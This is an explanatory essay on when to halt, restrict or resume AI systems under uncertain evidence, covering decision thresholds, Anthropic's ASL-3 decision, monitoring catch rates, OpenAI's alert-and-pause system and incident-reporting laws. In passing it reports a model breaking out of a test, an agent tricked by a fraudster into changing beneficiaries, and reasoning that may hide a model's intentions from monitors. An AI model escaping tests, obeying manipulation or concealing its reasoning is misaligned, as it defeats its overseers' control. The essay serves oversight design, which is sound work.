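If the evidence is still inconclusive when a decision is due, the outcome depends on who had the burden of proof. The project halts if the developer had to show that the system was safe, and continues if someone had to show that it was dangerous. If the document doesn't assign the burden of proof, whoever controls the launch decides.

The insurer runs into this just before its own launch. On 3 April, a security researcher warns it that a patient fraudster has tricked another company's agent, which runs on the same model, into changing beneficiaries. The researcher can't share the details. The insurer had accepted this very doubt in its safety case, and it now looks less remote. What happens next depends on which of these sentences is in its policy:

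> We will postpone the launch if we find that outsiders can trick the agent.

> We will launch only once we have shown that outsiders cannot easily trick the agent.

Given the same facts, the agent goes live on 6 April under the "if we find" wording, because nobody has found anything, but its launch is delayed under the "only once we have shown" wording.

The meaning of "we cannot rule it out" also depends on the policy. A developer can continue after such a finding if the policy calls for action only when tests prove a danger, but must act if the policy calls for action unless tests exclude the danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) put the burden on showing safety. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, stricter safeguards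 applied to any model that reached a capability threshold or that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one.

No test can completely exclude a danger, so a requirement to "rule out" danger, taken literally, would always lead to a halt. The policy has to specify how much doubt is enough to justify halting, which depends on how much harm would come from halting unnecessarily and from continuing when the danger is real.

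### Weighing the two mistakes

Postponing the launch for two weeks would give the insurer time to find and fix the weakness, but would cost £50,000 in overtime even if the weakness isn't real. If the insurer launches on time and the weakness is real, wrongful payouts, repairs and fines will cost £1 million. A needless halt wastes C = £50,000, while failing to halt an unsafe agent costs L = £950,000 more than halting would have.

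Let p be the probability that the agent is unsafe. Halting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and continuing is a mistake with probability p. The insurer should halt when the expected cost of continuing wrongly is the larger of the two:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

This rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

For the insurer, that is 50,000 / 1,000,000, or 5%. A manager who is 90% sure that the agent is fine should still postpone.

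The threshold is 5% only because L is 19 times C, so its match with the familiar 95% confidence level is a coincidence. If L equaled C, the threshold would be 50%. If L were a thousand times C, it would be about 0.1%, and a developer who was 99% sure its model was safe should still halt.

The rule's most serious gap concerns **losses that nobody can undo**. Expected costs are a good guide for a company that makes similar decisions many times and can absorb a bad result, but not when a loss could end the company or kill people. A developer that delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them later, but can't recall them once they are out.

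Waiting can also produce information. Deciding today has an expected cost of £50,000 whether the insurer launches or postpones. If it could first learn for certain whether the weakness was real, it would postpone only in the 5% of cases where it needed to, at an expected cost of £2,500. Learning this is therefore worth up to £47,500. If the probability of a real weakness were 1%, it would be worth only £9,500, because launching would already be the clear choice.

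The result changes again if a company counts only its own losses. Suppose £400,000 of the £950,000 would fall on bereaved families. An insurer that ignored their losses would halt at 8.3% instead of 5%. The gap can be much larger for AI developers. In its February risk report, Anthropic quotes an estimate that Covid-19 reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. If a delay cost a developer $5 billion and its model might cause a loss as large as Covid-19's, the developer should halt at a probability of about 1 in 2,800. If it counted only the possible loss of its own $500 billion value, it would wait until the probability reached 1 in 100.

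Needless halts hurt outsiders too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* recounts that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocks questions about toxins will sometimes block research that could lead to a similarly useful drug.

Finally, someone has to estimate p. One person might give the researcher's warning a 2% chance of being right and another 20%, and neither could prove the other wrong. It helps to ask whether anyone can defend a figure below 5%. If the threshold falls well inside the range of defensible estimates, the arithmetic can't settle the matter, and the decision has to depend on who bears the burden of proof.

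### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic had to make this choice about Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards.

The preparation started with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was far enough below the threshold not to need stricter safeguards, but it had improved on some of the biological tests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to put those safeguards on its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were needed. The company wanted them ready in time and expected to need practice.

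Opus 4's results on two long virology tasks were mixed. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the dangerous ability, a score above 80% as confirming it, and anything in between as calling for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, above the upper threshold, and 72% on the other, between the two thresholds.

Anthropic also ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had judged beforehand that a ratio up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but each average had a margin of 13 points either way. A crude calculation that pairs the extremes of those margins gives ratios from 1.3 to 6.3. Anthropic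 decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule the danger out. That seems right, although every plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Automatic filters began checking users' questions and the model's answers, at first only for biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around the filters and offered exemptions to vetted users. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief copying the model's weights, which are a large file, would be easier to catch.

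It released the model on the same day. Under this policy, the company responded to doubt about the threshold by applying safeguards, and it would have halted only if it had lacked them. Because it had built the safeguards in advance, caution added little burden, and when C is small, a low probability is enough to justify acting.

Inconclusive results did not always lead to stricter safeguards, however. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 also scored between 50% and 80% on both virology tasks, but Anthropic kept it on the ordinary safeguards. Its ratio in the planning trial was only 1.70, and outside experts rated it close to Sonnet 3.7. The decision was a reasonable judgement, but it means the written rule was less automatic than it looks. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4.

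Anthropic called the step provisional and said it might return to the old safeguards if further study showed that Opus 4 didn't need the new ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Anthropic's 2026 policy, said in February 2026 that the company had acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. He said that more than nine months after taking the step, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

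### What 153 novices could and couldn't show

Anthropic had run an earlier laboratory experiment in 2024 with eight people, giving some a version of Claude and the others only the internet. It saw no sign that the model helped. But both groups did surprisingly well, so the result was weak evidence either way, as Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges. The company then co-sponsored a much larger study.

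Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then worked alone in a real laboratory, with no instructor or written protocol, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

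They had five tasks, which together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus (one that makes cells glow green). The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Measure | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95% interval) |
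|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| A typical task, estimated from all the data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Hong and colleagues report no significant difference in the main outcome, but this doesn't show that AI made no difference. The interval is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The comparison depends on just nine people. If two more members of the AI group had finished, the ratio of success rates would have been about 1.2.

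The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial lost most of its *power*, the chance of detecting a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant result.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group grew the cells successfully, against 63% of the other group, a significant difference. The estimate of 1.42 comes from a model that pools all five tasks and puts the probability that AI helps at all at 86%. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after low completion rates spoiled the planned one, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to in advance.

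To show that a difference is too small to matter, a researcher has to say what size would matter and then show that the interval excludes it. The trial makes a fivefold increase look unlikely for novices using models from mid-2025. Even the top of its interval, 2.62, is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, though Anthropic was comparing scores for written plans and this trial counted people who finished. A doubling remains possible. By a standard approximation, a trial would need around 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of excluding a doubling if AI truly made no difference.

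The study also tested only part of what a weapons project involves. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than they would be in a real project. Better models or more skilled users could change the result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

The need for hands-on skill may not stop amateurs either. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

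### The grey zone

Anthropic calls its position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high. Stronger models are released before slower studies finish. The novice trial ended in August 2025, and by the time the results appeared in February, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.6.

Karnofsky argues against automatic halts because there may be a vast grey zone where the evidence is inconclusive. A developer enters this zone when it can no longer show that its model is safe. If its policy requires a halt at that point, it may have to stop for years without evidence that would persuade a government or a rival to stop as well. Rivals would carry on, and the company would seem to be raising a false alarm.

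By Karnofsky's argument, a halt by one company prevents less harm than it appears to, so L in the C/(C + L) rule should count only the loss that the halt would avert. If rivals would create nine tenths of the danger anyway, L falls to a tenth of its original value. With the insurer's figures, the threshold would rise from 5% to 34%.

The reply is that a cautious default matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because almost any policy leads to the right decision when the evidence is clear. If doubt always means "continue", a developer will run every model whose risk is unclear without restriction until there is proof of danger, and with biological weapons that proof could be an attack. The discount for rivals is also a problem because every developer can apply it, and then they all continue on the grounds that the others will.

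Karnofsky's argument is strong against a rule that a single company must halt all development for a long time at the first serious doubt. It is much weaker against cautious defaults in general, as Anthropic's conduct shows. Since Opus 4, the company has required ASL-3 safeguards for every model with similar or greater general capabilities. It now reserves its expensive planning trials for less capable models, to find out whether less protection would be enough. The most capable models get the safeguards without anyone having to prove they are dangerous, and Anthropic has kept releasing them.

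The hard cases are dangers that have no practical safeguard. Anthropic expects that some of the protections it once planned for more capable models may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. In these cases, the only choice may be whether to halt or continue, and the evidence can be very thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were mostly saturated by February 2026. The company based its finding that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers mainly on a survey of 16 staff. If doubt had meant a halt, those 16 people would have known that their answers could stop the company's work, so a rule like that needs judges from outside the company.

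### Between halting and carrying on

The insurer has more than two options for 6 April. It could launch but have staff approve every change of beneficiary, which would cost £10,000 and, it expects, prevent nine tenths of the loss. It could launch to a tenth of its customers. Or it could delay for two working days, at £5,000 a day, while testers try to reproduce the trick. Assume that the testers would find a real weakness four times in five and never raise a false alarm, and that if they found one, the insurer would delay for the full two weeks.

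| Response | Cost if the agent is safe | Cost if it is unsafe | Expected cost at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on time | £0 | £1,000,000 | £50,000 |
| Postpone for two weeks | £50,000 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Launch with staff approval | £10,000 | £110,000 | £15,000 |
| Launch to a tenth of customers | £45,000 | £145,000 | £50,000 |
| Test for two days, then decide | £10,000 | £242,000 (average) | £21,600 |

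Staff approval has a lower expected loss than either launching or postponing whenever p is between about 1% and 40%. The manager who said 2% and the colleague who said 20% would therefore both choose staff approval, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. When there is a good middle option, decision-makers often don't need to know the probability precisely.

The case for **stronger safeguards** depends on evidence that they work. If staff approval prevented half of the loss instead of nine tenths, its expected cost would rise to £35,000, and the two-day test would be the better choice. Such an estimate can be wrong if the safeguard isn't on everywhere. Anthropic's filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, starting in the month the safeguard began, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.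 A developer that releases a model because of a filter should check on the first day that the filter is on everywhere.

**Limited access** is most useful when the doubt is about who might misuse a model. Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted named individuals at large organisations from its biological filters, instead of exempting everyone there, though one life sciences company may still have up to 10,000 exemptions. Limiting access helps less if the worry is the model's own behaviour. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees of the two companies fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release. Keeping such a model in-house protects it from most criminals, but the model still works inside the company that builds its successors.

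**A staged release** costs the insurer as much as postponing in the table, so the only reason to choose it is what the insurer would learn. Two weeks with a tenth of the customers would produce about 4,000 tasks, enough to reveal a common fault, but a patient fraudster might not have started by then. Similarly, Anthropic expects a biological weapons attempt to take months, so a month without incident after release would be little evidence that the model is safe.

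These responses work better if a developer has planned them. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons but added protections against that danger anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this regular practice. Developers would keep their thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on which weapon-making bottlenecks a model has removed. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that without preparation, developers and officials would have to improvise when a model became biologically dangerous.

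**More testing** needs a deadline, and the deadline needs a default. Otherwise "we are still looking into it" becomes a decision to continue that nobody has made. The insurer can combine a test with the safeguard:

> We will launch on 6 April, and staff will approve every change of beneficiary. Two testers will try to reproduce the reported trick until 17 April. If they complete the agreed tests without reproducing the trick, staff approval ends on 20 April. If they reproduce it or have not finished the tests, staff approval continues.

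If the result is late, the customers now stay protected and the insurer pays for the delay, which gives it a reason to finish the test. Anthropic also defaulted to protection in its provisional decision about Opus 4, but it set no date for settling the question. The missing date is tolerable because the filter imposes little burden, but it would not be if a model were running unprotected while its developer waited for a trial.

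## Watching a running system and setting incident thresholds

The insurer's agent goes live on 6 April. Under its failure condition, the agent has failed if the auditors find five or more unauthorised changes in a week. The insurer chose that threshold before it learned that its auditors find only 80% of unauthorised changes, so it has to check whether five still makes sense. That depends on how many changes the auditors miss and how often an agent that is no worse than before would reach five by chance.

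### What the monitor sees

For each task, the insurer logs the customer's message, the field the agent changed, the old and new contents, the model version, and whether the identity check ran. The old contents matter most because, without them, an auditor may not recognise that an address was overwritten, and staff can't restore the original.

According to Blockchain News, an earlier OpenAI monitor for AI agents covered more than 99.9% of traffic and read whole conversations, including the model's written reasoning and the tools it called. That percentage is the share of activity the monitor checked, not the share of failures it caught. A monitor that reads everything can still miss half of the failures.

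Unmonitored activity can also matter far more than its share of the total suggests. Until August 2026, OpenAI monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest, not every run in which a model could use tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no monitor was running on the model that broke out of a test in July, because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

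The insurer estimates its catch rate by planting false changes. If the auditors find 40 out of 50, the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 90%, so planting more is worthwhile. The planted changes also have to resemble real failures, because auditors may spot an address in the wrong country but miss a beneficiary's misspelt surname.

Another way to estimate the catch rate is to compare the monitor's findings with a separate source. If customers complain about ten unauthorised changes and the auditors had already found eight of them, that also suggests a catch rate of four in five. OpenAI's earlier monitor passed a test like this, catching every case that employees had reported independently. But employees report only what they notice, so a monitor could pass and still miss every case too subtle for them to spot. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes broader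 checks on the current system: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and testers who try to beat the monitor.

The insurer also has to decide how soon an alert should arrive. The auditors report at noon on Tuesday about the week that ended on Sunday, so a fault that starts on a Monday morning can run for eight days. If the fault makes the agent fail at five times the tolerated rate, the agent would make about eleven unauthorised changes in that time. If the auditors checked every day and the manager acted on the fifth failure they found, the agent would typically stop after four or five days. This would cause no extra false alarms, because a week that has reached five failures by Thursday would also have reached five by Sunday.

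### How many failures are too many

Suppose first that the auditors miss nothing. At the tolerated rate, they would find two failures a week on average, and six or more in 1.7% of weeks. The chance of at least one week with six or more failures in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0166)⁵², or 58%. Seven or more failures would occur in 0.45% of weeks, and 21% of years would have at least one such week.

A trigger of seven works well if the auditors catch every failure. If the failure rate rose fivefold, to ten a week, perfect auditors would count seven or more in 87% of weeks. But auditors who caught only half of the failures would do so in 24% of weeks, and the insurer would wait about a month on average to learn of a serious fault.

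To choose a trigger, the manager needs to know how worrying a given count is. Say the manager starts with a 2% suspicion that the rate has risen fivefold, and otherwise assumes that it hasn't changed. Under the Poisson formula, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, k failures are

5ᵏ × e⁻⁸

times as likely at ten a week as at two. For six failures, this ratio is about 5.2. The odds of a rise were 2 to 98 and are now about 10.5 to 98, which is a probability of 9.7%. For five failures, the ratio is only 1.05, and the probability stays at 2.1%.

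Before the launch, the insurer compared the costs of the two possible mistakes and found that it should halt above 5%. If the stakes haven't changed, it should halt after six failures but continue after five, though about nine in ten halts at exactly six failures would be needless.

The rule is sensitive to the initial 2%, which is a guess. If the manager had started at 1%, six failures would give 5.0%, right at the halting point. Starting at 0.5%, it would take seven failures to reach that point.

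The same calculation gives a trigger for auditors who miss things:

| Share of failures caught | Trigger | Chance of a fivefold rise when the count just reaches the trigger | Weeks with a false alarm | Weeks in which a real fivefold rise sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 9.7% | 1.7% | 93% |
| Four in five | 5 | 9.6% | 2.4% | 90% |
| Half | 4 | 19% | 1.9% | 73% |
| Half, with an unsuitable trigger | 7 | 97% | Under 0.01% | 24% |

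Five is the right threshold for the insurer's auditors. At four, the probability of a fivefold rise would be about 2%, enough to justify a second look at the week's changes but not a halt. In the last row, the insurer would wait until it was almost certain of a fault before acting, even though no one had decided to require that much proof.

### Looking again every week

Anyone who looks often enough at ordinary data will eventually see something alarming. If each look has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 looks is 93%.

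Medical researchers face the same problem because they check a trial's results while it is running, in case the treatment is already clearly helping or hurting people. Each check includes the data from earlier ones, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than they would if each check used only new data. Even so, researchers who check seven times at the usual 5% standard have about a 17% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist.

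The researchers therefore set a *stopping boundary* in advance. *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (O'Brien and Fleming, 1979) proposed one that is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulates. To stop the trial at look k of K planned looks, the difference between the groups must exceed C × √(K/k) standard errors. C is set so that the risk of a false alarm over the whole trial is 5%. For seven looks, C is about 2.06, compared with 1.96 for a single look.

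The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial used this boundary in testing whether the drug propranolol reduced deaths among 3,837 people who had survived a heart attack. DeMets, Hardy and colleagues (1984) describe the decision in *Statistical Aspects of Early Termination in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial*. The figures are in standard errors:

| Look | Boundary | Difference in favour of the drug |
|---|---|---|
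| 1 | 5.46 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 3.86 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 3.15 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 2.73 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.44 | 2.34 |
| 6 | 2.23 | 2.82 |
| 7 | 2.06 | Trial already stopped |

The drug had met the ordinary standard of 1.96 by the second look, in October 1979. The trial stopped two years later, nine months ahead of schedule. By the end, 7.2% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 9.8% of those on a placebo. The boundary protected the trial against a false result, but patients in the placebo group went without a useful drug while it continued.

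In trials like this, an independent *data monitoring committee* of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the outcome reviews the interim results. They follow a written charter and usually advise the sponsor rather than decide. The sponsor and the doctors treating the patients generally don't see the comparison until the trial ends, so it can't influence how they run the trial.

AI developers could copy much of this arrangement, especially the charter and the appointment of a committee before anything goes wrong. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the behaviour of the models involved in the July break-out only after it happened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A trial's committee would have had access to the data from the start. However, trial committees usually meet every few months, which is too slow for some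 AI risks. At that pace, a committee can judge whether failures are becoming more common, but it can't respond in time to a model that is breaking out of a test.

The boundary is a poor fit for the insurer's agent. It is strict early on because researchers worry about stopping a trial for a benefit that later disappears. An agent that goes badly wrong in its first week should be stopped that week, but a bar of 5.46 standard errors might keep it running. For a similar reason, trial committees often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. Unlike a trial, the agent also has no planned end or comparison group, and it may change whenever the supplier updates it.

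The *cumulative sum*, a factory inspection method that Page (1954) introduced in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*, suits continuous operation better. In one version for the insurer, the auditors add each week's failures to a running total and subtract three, never letting the total fall below zero. They raise the alarm when the total reaches five. If they find 4, 5, 4 and 5 failures in successive weeks, the total goes from 1 to 3 to 4 to 6. They therefore raise the alarm in the fourth week, although no single week had six failures.

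If the auditors miss nothing, this method gives a false alarm about once every three and a half years and detects a doubled failure rate after about five weeks on average. A trigger of seven in a single week gives a false alarm about every four years but takes nine weeks to detect the doubling. The insurer could use the running total for slow declines and keep the weekly trigger for sudden ones.

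Some statisticians object to adjusting for the number of looks. They argue that if the evidence puts the chance of a fault at 9.7%, that figure holds no matter how often anyone has looked. This is a good argument for how to decide on the day, as long as the 2% starting estimate was fair. But false alarms still cost money and try people's patience, and a manager who has cut off the agent for three false alarms will probably hesitate the fourth time.

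### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

A weekly count is far too slow for a model that might break into another company's systems. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a rule for this danger that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

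The process could therefore take an hour from the first sign of trouble to the pause. The monitoring is required for any use of Astra with tools, and for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools.

An invented example shows why the monitor needs several layers. Suppose a training run produces 10 billion tokens a day and the detectors wrongly flag one in a million, which makes 10,000 false flags a day. That is far more than any team could examine at 30 minutes each. If three further layers each dismiss 95% of the false flags that reach them, only about one a day reaches a person. But if the detectors and the three layers each also miss 5% of the real problems, the system catches only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of them. It would catch fewer if a model learned to act in ways that none of the layers recognised.

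This is a concern because the investigators rely partly on the model's written reasoning. Research by Anthropic and others has found that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual motives (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference (running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights) takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference itself. If the company monitored half of its inference, monitoring would add about 10% to its total inference compute. The Next Web points out that OpenAI hasn't said what share it monitors. OpenAI says it won't pass the cost on to customers.

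Demanding conclusive proof that an alert is false before clearing it makes sense when a break-out could do a thousand times as much harm as a pause. That standard is hard to maintain, because after fifty false alerts in a row, a tired engineer may accept two minutes of checking as conclusive proof that the fifty-first is false. A developer could measure this by planting realistic alerts and counting how many the teams wrongly clear.

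A monitor can also pause a session before anyone has confirmed a problem. OpenAI describes one for long-running models that pauses the session when it detects a possible attempt to bypass a restriction, then lets the user resume if the alarm was false. This causes more interruptions, but the model can't do further damage while someone decides whether to resume.

The company's research systems have moved in the same direction since August. In November, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reported that the monitors could raise an alert or pause a task themselves, depending on the risk. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out these stops. It halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work also stops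 automatically if the monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

The insurer can borrow the idea that a broken monitor should stop the system. At present, if the auditors are ill, there is no count and the agent carries on. The insurer changes its rule:

> The audit team checks every change daily. After the fourth unauthorised change in a week, the team rechecks that week's work within one day. After the fifth, the agent automatically loses access to live records. The agent also loses access if the team has not entered the previous day's count by noon.

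### When the law requires a report

A developer may also have to report an incident to the authorities, usually one much more serious than five wrong addresses. The four most important sets of rules define an incident differently.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* summarises the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that California's Senate Bill 53 covers. One is when a catastrophic risk materialises. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains that a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it more closely with California's law but kept a shorter deadline.

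The EU has two sets of rules. Its Code of Practice is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the Code's shortest deadlines with the American ones. Article 73 of the AI Act is for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

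| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline for reporting | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Tampering with a model that causes serious harm; a catastrophe; loss of control that causes injury or major property damage; a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incidents, in terms close to California's | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
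| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Published July 2025; voluntary |
| Article 73 (EU AI Act) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

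The deadlines are hard to compare because they run from different events. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), written before the amendments, says that California's 15 days run from discovery and New York's 72 hours from the developer's determination. Suppose a developer notices something odd on 1 March and determines on 20 March that it was an incident. If discovery means first noticing the event, the California report is due on 16 March and the New York report on 23 March, even though New York allows only a fifth as much time.

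Neither reporting deadline starts to run if nobody notices the event. A developer with poor monitoring will therefore have fewer incidents to report, and a regulator won't be able to tell why from the reports. California and New York ask for the same four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. CounselStack gives California's wording and IRMI gives New York's. A regulator who also asked what share of failures the developer's monitor catches could tell whether a low number of reports reflected few incidents or poor monitoring.

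None of the four deadlines is for stopping the system. Under SB 53, a developer can discover an incident, leave the model running, and file its report two weeks later without missing the deadline. In 15 days the insurer's agent would handle about 43,000 tasks, and at five times the tolerated failure rate it would make about 21 unauthorised changes. Article 73 comes closest to requiring a halt. The provider must investigate and take corrective action, and the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing the system from the market. Elsewhere, any obligation to stop must come from another part of the law or from the developer's own framework, which California requires large developers to follow.

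A company that used these definitions as its halt conditions would act very late. The insurer's agent could send medical letters to the wrong address every week without meeting California's definition. Data protection law would probably require a report but wouldn't specify how many wrong letters should end the agent's access.

### Near misses and missing reports

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a wrong address that a clerk corrects before the post goes out. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they can reveal a fault sooner. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a hill on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. Since 1976, NASA has run a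 confidential system for American crews to report such events.

Reporting laws for AI leave out most near misses. California defines four kinds of incident, and all but one, a model deliberately evading safeguards, require actual harm. The state must start publishing anonymised annual summaries of incidents by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips, but other developers may not see a warning until many months after the incident.

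Developers can fill part of the gap themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for disclosing concerning behaviour, with six reports from the previous six months. These disclosures are valuable to other developers, who may be training models in similar ways. But the six reports are weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, because OpenAI chooses what to publish.

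People inside a company also have reasons to stay quiet. An auditor may be tempted to call the fifth unauthorised change a misunderstanding if counting it would cut off an agent that everyone depends on. The insurer counts doubtful cases as failures partly for this reason. The EU Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers.

Better reporting can look like a decline in safety. Suppose the agent makes five unauthorised changes a week and the auditors improve from finding 40% of them to finding 80%. The average count doubles from two to four, though the agent hasn't changed. If the insurer responded by blaming the auditors or the agent's team, the count would soon fall again because they would report less. The insurer should recalculate the trigger whenever the catch rate changes, and exclude voluntary reports of near misses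 from the count that leads to a halt.

The insurer's other trigger, more than 1,400 skipped identity checks in a week, avoids much of this problem because the log counts them and nobody has to admit a mistake. If the agent became a fifth worse at everything, the total would pass 1,400 in the first week about 86% of the time.

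## Halting a system and deciding when to resume

On Monday 25 May, seven weeks after the launch, the insurer's auditors check Sunday's work and find the week's fifth unauthorised change. The agent automatically loses access to live records, and staff take over its queue, which costs £25,000 a week in overtime. The plan has worked so far, but the insurer never decided who could turn the agent back on or what that person would need to see first. By Wednesday, the head of operations wants an answer.

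### Who may stop it and who may start it again

A company can safely let many people halt a system, including junior staff, because a needless halt usually costs some money and can end within hours. A mistaken restart can repeat the harm, and the person keenest to restart is often the one whose budget pays for the halt. The insurer therefore lets any auditor stop the agent, but only the head of data protection, whose budget doesn't cover the overtime, can restart it.

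Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide when to halt and when to resume. The officer also rules on what the policy means in doubtful cases. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to agree only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This exception is sensible, because any developer that wants to restart can argue that its rivals are carrying on, so restarting adds little risk. In other cases, the two executives can end a halt and also judge whether ending it was justified. They can't loosen the policy by themselves, since the board has to approve changes in consultation with the Trust.

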